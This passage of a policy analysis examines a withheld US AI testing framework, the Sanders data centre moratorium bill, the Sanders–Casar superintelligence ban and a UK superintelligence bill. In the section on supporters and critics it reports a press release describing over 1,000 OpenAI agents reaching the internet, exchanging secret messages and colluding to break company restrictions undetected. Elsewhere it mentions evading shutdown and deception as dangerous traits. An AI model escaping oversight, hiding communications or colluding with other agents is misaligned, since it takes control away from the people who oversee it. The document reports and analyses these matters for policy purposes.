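*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and then sued. The government had produced 132 pages by mid-September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), which describes the framework as only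 "very partly" revealed.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in a letter of 30 October. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority.

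The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework, which cover classified information, material that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and advice. The third looks weak because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted. But one valid exemption is enough, and judges usually defer to the government on classified information.

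The government has good reason to keep the hacking test itself secret, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test and foreign governments could learn what the NSA can measure. Those reasons don't explain why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can contest it.

### The six questions

| Question | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework |
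| --- | --- | --- |
| What act does the rule stop? | Giving foreign persons access, which in practice ended all access | Legally, none |
| What brings a model under it? | The letter named two models and gave no general criterion | A classified NSA threshold |
| Who can say yes? | The Commerce Secretary | No public answer, though two White House offices made the request |
| What must that body find? | No public standard beyond "appropriate safeguards" | No public answer |
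| What happens if nobody acts? | The models stay blocked | The developer may release, but risks a letter like Anthropic's |
| Who can change the threshold or end the scheme? | The Commerce Secretary can withdraw the letter | The NSA director sets the threshold and the president can revoke the order |

A threshold based on hacking ability avoids the main weakness of one set at 10^26 operations, because training a model more efficiently doesn't exempt it. But a developer can't work out for itself whether it is covered and has to ask. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for an answer and leaves little room to challenge the answer.

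The lack of a standard for approval is a bigger problem. Companies can't prepare for the review if they don't know what officials are looking for, and a court or Congress can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by *Lawfare* in October, Conner (2026) lists further unknowns, including who has access to the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect safety testing abroad, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before its launch.

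### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner makes this argument at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. He also argues that, without published rules, a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

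People with quite different views of regulation agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation, which opposes compulsory testing, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" approval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release.

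The administration denies that it controls releases in this way. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time of the order, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that the letter to Anthropic rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

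Kessler then gave the strongest support for Conner's argument. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the process in the order, and that the industry now knew this. The process is therefore voluntary only in a narrow legal sense, because developers who stay out risk having their models restricted.

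Still, calling this a "licensing system" is an overstatement. Anthropic needed a licence only for foreign users and only after release. No law barred OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6, and the evidence for such a system comes mainly from two episodes in one month. The executive has an informal veto that it can use selectively. Developers might well prefer an actual licence, which would at least come with criteria and a right of appeal.

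### How Congress has responded

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. Two of the signatories later introduced bills. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

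At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so Congress could make the increase conditional on published criteria. According to Conner, several senators also wrote to the administration about the framework.

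*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, says legislators might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An override by joint resolution of disapproval would be hard to use, because the president could veto the resolution to protect the administration's decision. Congress would have more control if each restriction expired after a short period unless both houses voted to extend it.

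## The data centre moratorium that only a new law could end

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026, would require companies to stop building and upgrading AI data centres on the day it became law. The ban would have no exceptions or end date, and no official could lift it, so it would last until Congress voted to end it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June.

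### What would have to stop

A site counts as an AI data centre under the bill if it meets either of two tests:

- **Use.** Someone uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale". This test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale".
- **Equipment.** The site can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers) or cools its hardware with liquid.

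Under the second test, inspectors don't need to find out what a company does inside the building. The test would also cover some sites that have little to do with AI, probably including the Energy Department's own largest supercomputers.

Twenty megawatts is enough to train a frontier model slowly. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 20-megawatt site would take about seven months to reach 10^26 operations. Adjacent or connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company couldn't stay below the limit by dividing a campus among its subsidiaries.

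The first test has a drafting flaw like the one in S. 5616. It covers sites that "are used" for AI, but a data centre under construction is not yet in use. The equipment test would still cover most large projects. However, a company might put up a smaller building, describe it as ordinary cloud storage and fill it with AI chips later. The government would then have to argue that the conversion was an upgrade. Adding "or that the owner intends to use" would fix the flaw.

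Construction may not "commence or proceed", so work would also stop on half-finished sites. Companies would have a strong reason to hurry their projects while Congress debated the bill. The bill does not define "upgrading" either. Replacing a failed chip with a newer model might count, and so might installing new racks to protect model weights from thieves. The bill covers upgrades to existing centres, so it is broader than the moratorium on "all new AI data center projects" described in the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026).

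Unlike S. 2938 and S. 5616, the bill sets no fine or prison sentence for breaking the ban. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. For anything stronger, the Justice Department would presumably have to ask a federal court to order the builders to stop.

The Secretary would also publish a report every three months on each AI data centre, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips at a site or the models that companies train there, so legislators would learn much less about whether AI was becoming more dangerous than about how data centres affect their neighbours.

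### Who would decide what

The ban would last until Congress enacted one or more laws to end it. Those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly and "ensure" several results. The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective. Workers would share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth. Data centres built afterwards could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities they affect could reject them.

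The bill therefore involves several separate decisions, and Congress would make only one of them directly.

| Decision | Who would make it | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the ban on construction | Congress, by a new law | The ban continues |
| Approving an AI product | "The Federal Government", under a future law | The future law would have to settle this; until it passes, companies need no approval |
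| Approving a data centre after the moratorium | The communities it would affect, under a future law | The future law would have to settle this |
| Allowing exports of AI hardware to a country | Presumably the Secretary of Commerce, who would compare that country's laws with the listed conditions | The exports remain banned |

The federal approval that the bill requires would most likely come from an agency, because the phrase "safe and effective" resembles the standard for drugs. But the words "the Federal Government" are broad enough to allow Congress to vote on new models instead.

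S. 4214 leaves nearly every detail of that review to the later law. It doesn't define "AI product", which could mean anything from a frontier model to a phone app with a chatbot. It names no reviewer, sets no deadline and gives no grounds for refusal beyond the general aims. In writing the later law, Congress would have to answer all the questions the 2023 licensing framework left open.

The moratorium could end when Congress enacts an approval law, which might be years before an agency has the staff and tests to apply it. Congress could avoid this gap by writing that law so that construction resumes only once the agency has begun its reviews.

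### Why the conditions could not bind a later Congress

The Constitution gives every Congress the same power to make laws, so one Congress can't prevent the next from repealing what it passed. A later Congress that wanted more data centres could repeal S. 4214 with a one-sentence law, without requiring approval for any AI product or doing anything for workers. The repeal would need only the same votes as any other law, usually including 60 in the Senate to end debate.

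Congress can't bind later Congresses to the requirement for an *express* termination either. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a similar clause in an 1871 law, under which a new Act that reduces a criminal penalty doesn't help people who committed their crimes earlier unless the Act expressly provides for it. In 2010 Congress shortened some drug sentences without such a provision. The Court still applied the shorter sentences to people who committed their crimes before the change but were sentenced after it, because Congress had made its intention clear enough. A later Congress could likewise end the moratorium without expressly saying so, if its intention was clear.

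The clause would still prevent some disputes. Suppose Congress passed a law on approving AI products and, a year later, a tax on AI companies that paid for benefits to workers. Without the clause, a builder could claim that the conditions had been met and restart work, and a judge would have to decide whether the two laws "ensure" that workers gain. With the clause, the builder would only have to check whether Congress had enacted a sentence ending the moratorium. The president could not declare the conditions satisfied, and a law that funded a data centre or sped up permits would be unlikely to end the ban by accident.

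A moratorium is easier to end when it depends on one official, as happened in Texas. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to data centre approvals in September, during the election campaign. He lost in November, and the state had lifted the halt by the end of that month. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had predicted on her campaign website that he would probably lift it. Under S. 4214, a president who wanted to end the moratorium would have to persuade both houses of Congress.

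The bill is less clear about what happens if a later law ends the moratorium but meets only some of the conditions. The provision ending the moratorium has to be part of the laws that "ensure" the listed results, so an opponent of a new data centre might sue and argue that the moratorium still applied. A court would most likely follow the newer law. Congress could remove the doubt by repealing the moratorium outright, although legislators would then have to admit that they were dropping the conditions.

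The conditions are therefore a bargaining position that later legislators could abandon. They might still change the politics, because AI companies can build data centres today without any new federal law but would need one under the moratorium. Some companies might accept product approval in exchange for permission to build. Others would probably lobby for a repeal that didn't require product approval.

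### Whether stopping construction would stop dangerous AI

S. 4214 does not restrict training or release. Until the later law required approval, a company could use its existing data centres to train a more capable model, even a dangerous one, and sell it without testing it or getting anyone's permission.

The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, which it regards as a threat to human survival, but it opposes slowing AI with a data centre moratorium. Leahy and Alfour gave the group's reasons in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* in April 2026. They expect companies that can't build new centres to spend the money and talent on better algorithms, which would make the existing centres more powerful. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, estimated that it may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent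 model now costs about $73.

That comparison somewhat overstates the problem for the bill. Faster and cheaper chips account for part of the fall in cost, and the ban on upgrades would keep most new chips out of American data centres. Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, so a shortage would slow that work. But Anthropic's December figures on its training compute support the same conclusion as the GPT-2 example.

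A moratorium would slow AI progress considerably without stopping it, because training would still become more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that training becomes three times as efficient every year and that companies would otherwise double their computing power every year. After two years, they could train models 36 times as demanding by today's standards without a moratorium, but only 9 times as demanding with one. Companies could also protect their training runs by giving customers less computing power, so the public might notice slower and more expensive services before progress at the frontier slowed.

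Some of the sponsors' language fits this modest aim. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up". A ban with gaps could still serve that purpose. A delay of a year or two would be valuable if Congress used it to pass an approval law, but much less valuable if Congress remained deadlocked while algorithms improved.

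### Moving abroad, and the ban on chip exports

Leahy and Alfour also argue that American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. They do not discuss section 4 of the bill, the sponsors' answer to this problem. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale training or use of AI, to any country without laws comparable to those in the bill's list of conditions.

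At first the ban would cover almost every country, including Britain and the members of the EU. The United States would not have the laws it demanded of others. An American company could no longer ship Nvidia chips to a new site in the Gulf, which would remove much of the advantage of leaving the country. It could still rent computers that were already abroad, and the ban would not restrict chips that China designs and makes for itself. Cutting off allies might also give Chinese chipmakers new customers.

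The export ban has no termination clause. If Congress passed the approval law and ended the construction moratorium, sales to a country without comparable laws would still be illegal until that country changed its rules or Congress amended section 4. The foreign laws would presumably have to resemble the American ones on union labour and subsidies as well as on safety. A drafter who mainly wanted other countries to adopt safety rules would require their laws to match only the product approval condition.

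Sanders's office overstates the effect of the export ban when it claims the ban would "stop a global race" in AI, because China could still compete with the hardware it has and the chips it can make. Competition from China is the objection that American politicians raise most often. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy" and said it would let China move quicker, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Sanders's answer is for the two countries to cooperate on regulating AI, which he called for at a Capitol event with American and Chinese scientists, according to Responsible Statecraft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals" to advise on American rules.

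ControlAI applies the China argument to data centres but not to superintelligence. It would support a country banning superintelligence even if no other country did, because it thinks nobody could control such a system and even its owner would be safer without it. But data centres also support medicine, science, business and the armed forces, so a country that stopped building them alone would lose those benefits while its rivals kept them, which the group calls "unilateral disarmament". It prefers international agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, with monitoring and penalties for countries that break the rules.

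The bill's findings give some support to that approach. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favour of slowing down, but both made their support conditional on others doing the same. The findings also quote a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The bill contains no such prohibition, though Sanders later sponsored a separate bill to ban superintelligence. The weakness of ControlAI's plan is that nothing slows down until there is an agreement, and reaching one could take longer than developing the technology.

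### Support in Congress and disagreement about the ending

In December 2025, Bernie Sanders became probably the first member of Congress to back a national moratorium on data centres, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). He introduced S. 4214 alone, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on it after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House bill began with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). LegiScan later listed 15 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats.

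Support outside Congress was broader. In June, more than 520 organisations asked for a national moratorium on very large data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Sanders's office had counted more than 100 local moratoriums by March.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the group's estimate that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023. Existing centres could keep running under the bill, so most of those jobs would remain. Construction workers and towns expecting tax revenue from new sites could lose more.

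The November elections improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both houses, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that several current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol on 17 November to call for a moratorium. One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how most major bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, the main committee for the House bill, had endorsed a national moratorium in June. The present bills will lapse in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, would probably veto a moratorium.

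The supporters also disagree about what should end the moratorium. Rep. Frank Pallone's conditions are protection for air, water and power bills, according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In November, Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium, and his spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that rates won't rise, according to a Washington Examiner report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Neither man's stated conditions include federal approval of AI products, although Hawley has supported licensing and testing elsewhere.

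Even the condition about energy costs has been hard to legislate. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill on the subject because they thought it too weak. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan says developers should pay for the extra power they need, but calls a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response".

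If voters are mainly concerned about their electricity bills, a law that protected them from higher bills could remove much of the support for a moratorium. Congress might then let construction resume without requiring approval for any AI product. The sponsors could reduce that risk by putting the approval requirement in the moratorium bill, with its own starting date, so that it would stay in force after the moratorium ended.

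## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Six months after proposing the data centre moratorium, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would restrict AI models directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department was ready to regulate it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the plan on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September.

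Congress would probably have to pass a new law to lift the ban, while the department could end the pause itself. But the ban may be so broad that the department would have few advanced models left to approve.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | Who could allow it | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait | Congress, by a new law | The ban continues |
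| Pause | Development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | The new department, once it has staff and rules | The pause continues |
| Approval after the pause | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, and each public release | The department | Presumably the developer has to wait |

### Who would end the pause

Press reports differ on what would end the pause, and one contradicts itself. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, first reports that the pause would last until Congress establishes safety rules, but later says the new department would set them. The later version is right. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the bill and the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders's data centre bill,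 by contrast, requires a further Act of Congress to end its pause.

Congress could still prolong the pause indirectly by refusing to fund the department or confirm its head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011 without a director because Senate Republicans had promised to block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. Nominees no longer need 60 votes, so blocking one today would require a Senate majority.

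The president would probably have more influence than Congress. A president who disliked the pause could quickly set up a small department and have it issue short, permissive rules that might still count as "clear", while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts vacant. To prevent both, the bill would need to specify which posts must be filled and what the rules must contain. It could also keep the pause in force until Congress approved the first set of rules by joint resolution, the method S. 2938 uses for changes to its threshold.

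The ban on superintelligence has no comparable ending. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of 3 September, says the agency would enforce the ban and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It mentions no power to grant exceptions, even for a system that its developer could prove safe.

### What the department would approve

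After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would therefore license companies as well as models, and would see the plans for a model before the model could be tested.

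The department would write the rules for these reviews, with scientific and technical advice from a board of AI experts. It would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, apparently including while a company was using them internally, a period that S. 2938 leaves largely unsupervised.

Removing a dangerous capability may be the department's hardest task. Developers can train a model to refuse a request, but the ability often remains in the weights, and someone with a copy can train the refusals away. Under the September summary, such a system would still count as superintelligent if people could "easily" modify it to reach the forbidden level.

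The threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the same as the figure Anthropic has proposed since June. The pause would still let companies improve models just below the threshold, so more efficient training would weaken this limit too.

### Whether current models are already superintelligent

According to Stan, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

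Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had used a looser first test, which included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Under that wording, a system that only equalled people would have counted, and a broad range can be far fewer than most domains or tasks.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If he was right, Astra met the earlier definition almost automatically, since AGI is defined as matching people at most mental work.

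The answer is less certain under the later wording because it depends on which humans and tasks the comparison uses. The leading models of late 2026 plausibly beat an average adult at most work done by typing, such as translating a letter or writing a program. They would do less well against the best specialist in each field. A model could also beat people on 60 of one set of 100 tasks but only 40 of another. The definition in S. 2938 is narrower because it also requires autonomy and the potential for self-modification.

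A prosecutor could therefore make a serious case that some existing models are superintelligent under the bill. The definition would be clearer if the bill named the comparison group and required the department to publish a fixed set of tests. Companies would then know the limit, but they could also train a model to score just below it. The British superintelligence bill posed the same problem of definition.

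The second test does not compare the system with people, so it might cover a specialised system that could design a pathogen and arrange its release but was useless at everything else. Nobody can safely test directly for the ability to disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, obtaining money and evading shutdown, and could easily disagree about whether these together would be enough. The September summary also counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, a phrase that could cover a very effective propaganda tool.

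### The ban on precursors

Even if no current model is superintelligent, the bill probably bans the leading ones anyway. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The ban includes internal deployment. The bill lists six such traits, among them the capacity to:

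- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill covers the frontier models companies develop today. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By that description, current models have two of the six traits.

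Independent evidence supports this. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People can argue about whether a doubling means AI "greatly" accelerates research, but as Reason points out, the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, and it sets no minimum degree of automation.

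Deception is an even broader category. A poker program bluffs, and a chatbot can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one. The poker program's owner could argue that its bluffing could never "lead to" superintelligence, but the maker of a general-purpose model would find that defence harder to make.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is true of the pause, which applies only above a compute threshold. But the precursor ban depends on what a system can do, so it could cover models that medical researchers use. The ban also covers possession, so it could apply to someone who downloaded an open-weight model before the bill passed and kept it afterwards.

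The two parts of the bill therefore conflict, because the department could not lawfully approve a model that the ban made illegal to possess. Its approval process would matter only for models that took at least 10^25 operations to train and had none of the six traits. Developers may not know how to build a useful general-purpose model that cannot deceive anyone.

The sponsors may want to remove the most capable current models, since they say companies are already losing control of them. In that case, the bill would recall existing models as well as pause new ones, and businesses and hospitals that rely on the existing models would need time to replace them. If the sponsors want to stop only the next generation, the bill would need to set a minimum level for each trait. For weapons, they could borrow the approach of S. 5616, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without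 a frontier model.

### Who would rule on a model, and the penalties

The department would make the first judgment, but it would not exist when the bill became law. If the ban took effect immediately, as the pause would, companies would have to judge their own models until the department was set up, and the Justice Department would decide whom to prosecute.

Courts would have the final say on what the definition means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could strengthen the department's position by expressly authorising it to define the terms. In a criminal trial, a jury would decide whether the particular system met the definition.

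An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill. S. 5616 would have imprisoned only people who knowingly deployed a model that an official had already prohibited. The Sanders–Casar bill also punishes reckless violations, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so an executive who had read the sponsors' description of current models would have trouble claiming to be unaware of the risk.

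Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for vagueness because it required judges to estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. A ban on traits that "could lead to" a technology with no agreed way to recognise it might meet a similar challenge, although the list of six traits makes the ban more definite. The bill would be less vulnerable if prison applied only after the department had told a company that a particular system was illegal. To stop companies from hiding systems until then, the bill could require them to report any model that came close to the limit.

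Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. Sanders and Casar name no smaller penalty for companies in their summary. Dissolving Google over one model would also affect its search engine, email and maps, so a government might well hesitate. Large daily fines and a power to seize the model would be easier to use. Destroying a system is also irreversible, so the developer should be able to appeal first, with the system switched off until the appeal is decided.

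### Supporters and critics

The sponsors rely heavily on recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident, revealed in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The release also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay their work if safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to enforce them. These promises support the pause better than the ban, because the companies agreed to stop under certain conditions, while the ban is permanent whatever safeguards a company has.

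Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, said an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

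ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It said this on 3 September, before the sponsors released the bill's text, but the broad precursor ban has since strengthened the objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who takes the danger seriously, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

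Other critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't address the concern that China would continue. The bill would direct the AI and State Departments to seek agreements banning superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. ControlAI's reasoning about systems that nobody can control implies that the concern about China applies more to the pause than to the ban.

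### Prospects after the November elections

In September the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune. The Democratic victories improved its chances, but S. 5493 will lapse in early January along with the data centre bills. A new version would still need 60 votes in the Senate and would probably face a veto. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

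The bill may matter more as a statement of what progressives want from their next presidential candidate. They see the ban as a top priority for possible candidates as well as for Congress, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

Casar now favours starting with a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the skinny bill would work, he pointed to the September bill. But Reason notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

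If the skinny bill copied the first precursor trait, it too would ban models that already exist, because it would forbid a *capacity* to automate research. It could instead forbid an activity, such as letting an AI system start a large training run or change its successor's training without a named person's approval. A company can control what it lets a model do more easily than what the model is able to do, and an inspector could check the company's records for the approvals. A company could comply by having staff approve every request without examining it, so the law would also have to require a real review.

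## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, would ban superintelligence much as the Sanders–Casar bill would. The Sanders–Casar bill would also have a department approve lesser systems, but the UK bill has no approval process. Ministers could not permit anyone to build a superintelligence in Britain. They would restrict the abilities and research that lead towards superintelligence, mostly through regulations that Parliament could reject but would not have to approve.

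### The two texts and the bill's progress

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Its full draft from May 2026, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. The group published a text again on 7 September, the day before Sobel presented the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

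The September bill seems to follow the May draft closely. Its definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". This should make no difference, because the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes. Both texts also restrict precursors to superintelligence, create offences punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. Other details may have changed between May and September.

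Sobel proposed the legislation as a private member's bill, which is a bill from an MP who is not a minister. He used the Ten Minute Rule, under which a backbencher makes a short speech for a new law, another MP may speak against it, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. The House often agrees without a vote, so its permission is weak evidence of how many MPs support the bill.

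*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives 13 November, a Friday, as the date for the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. On such Fridays, many private members' bills compete for a few hours of debate. Once that time runs out, a single shout of "Object" can postpone a bill. *Friday 11th July 2025* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records that MPs postponed bills on hospice funding and inflation targets in this way until September. Without government support, Sobel's bill is likely to be postponed in the same way until the parliamentary session ends and the bill lapses.

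### What counts as superintelligence

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can do serious harm to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition avoids a difficulty in the Sanders–Casar bill, because nobody has to decide which humans and which tasks to compare a system with. The test is whether the British state could still deal with the system. But the weakest verb in the list, "circumvent", makes the definition broad. For example, a model might be able to break into the electricity grid's control systems and hide its tracks too well for the police to trace it. It could then seriously damage national security by circumventing one of the four authorities, even if it was useless for anything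 else.

The definition also doesn't require the system to act by itself, so a hacking tool that needed a skilled human operator might count. Sobel had earlier proposed a narrower definition in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to meet all three conditions.

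The bill has no compute threshold or revenue test, so more efficient training can't take a dangerous model outside the law, as it could under S. 2938. But developers also have no number to check to see whether a model is covered. The home secretary, who would run the scheme, has no power to change the definition by regulation. A jury would decide whether a model meets it, as under the Sanders–Casar bill.

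### Three kinds of precursor

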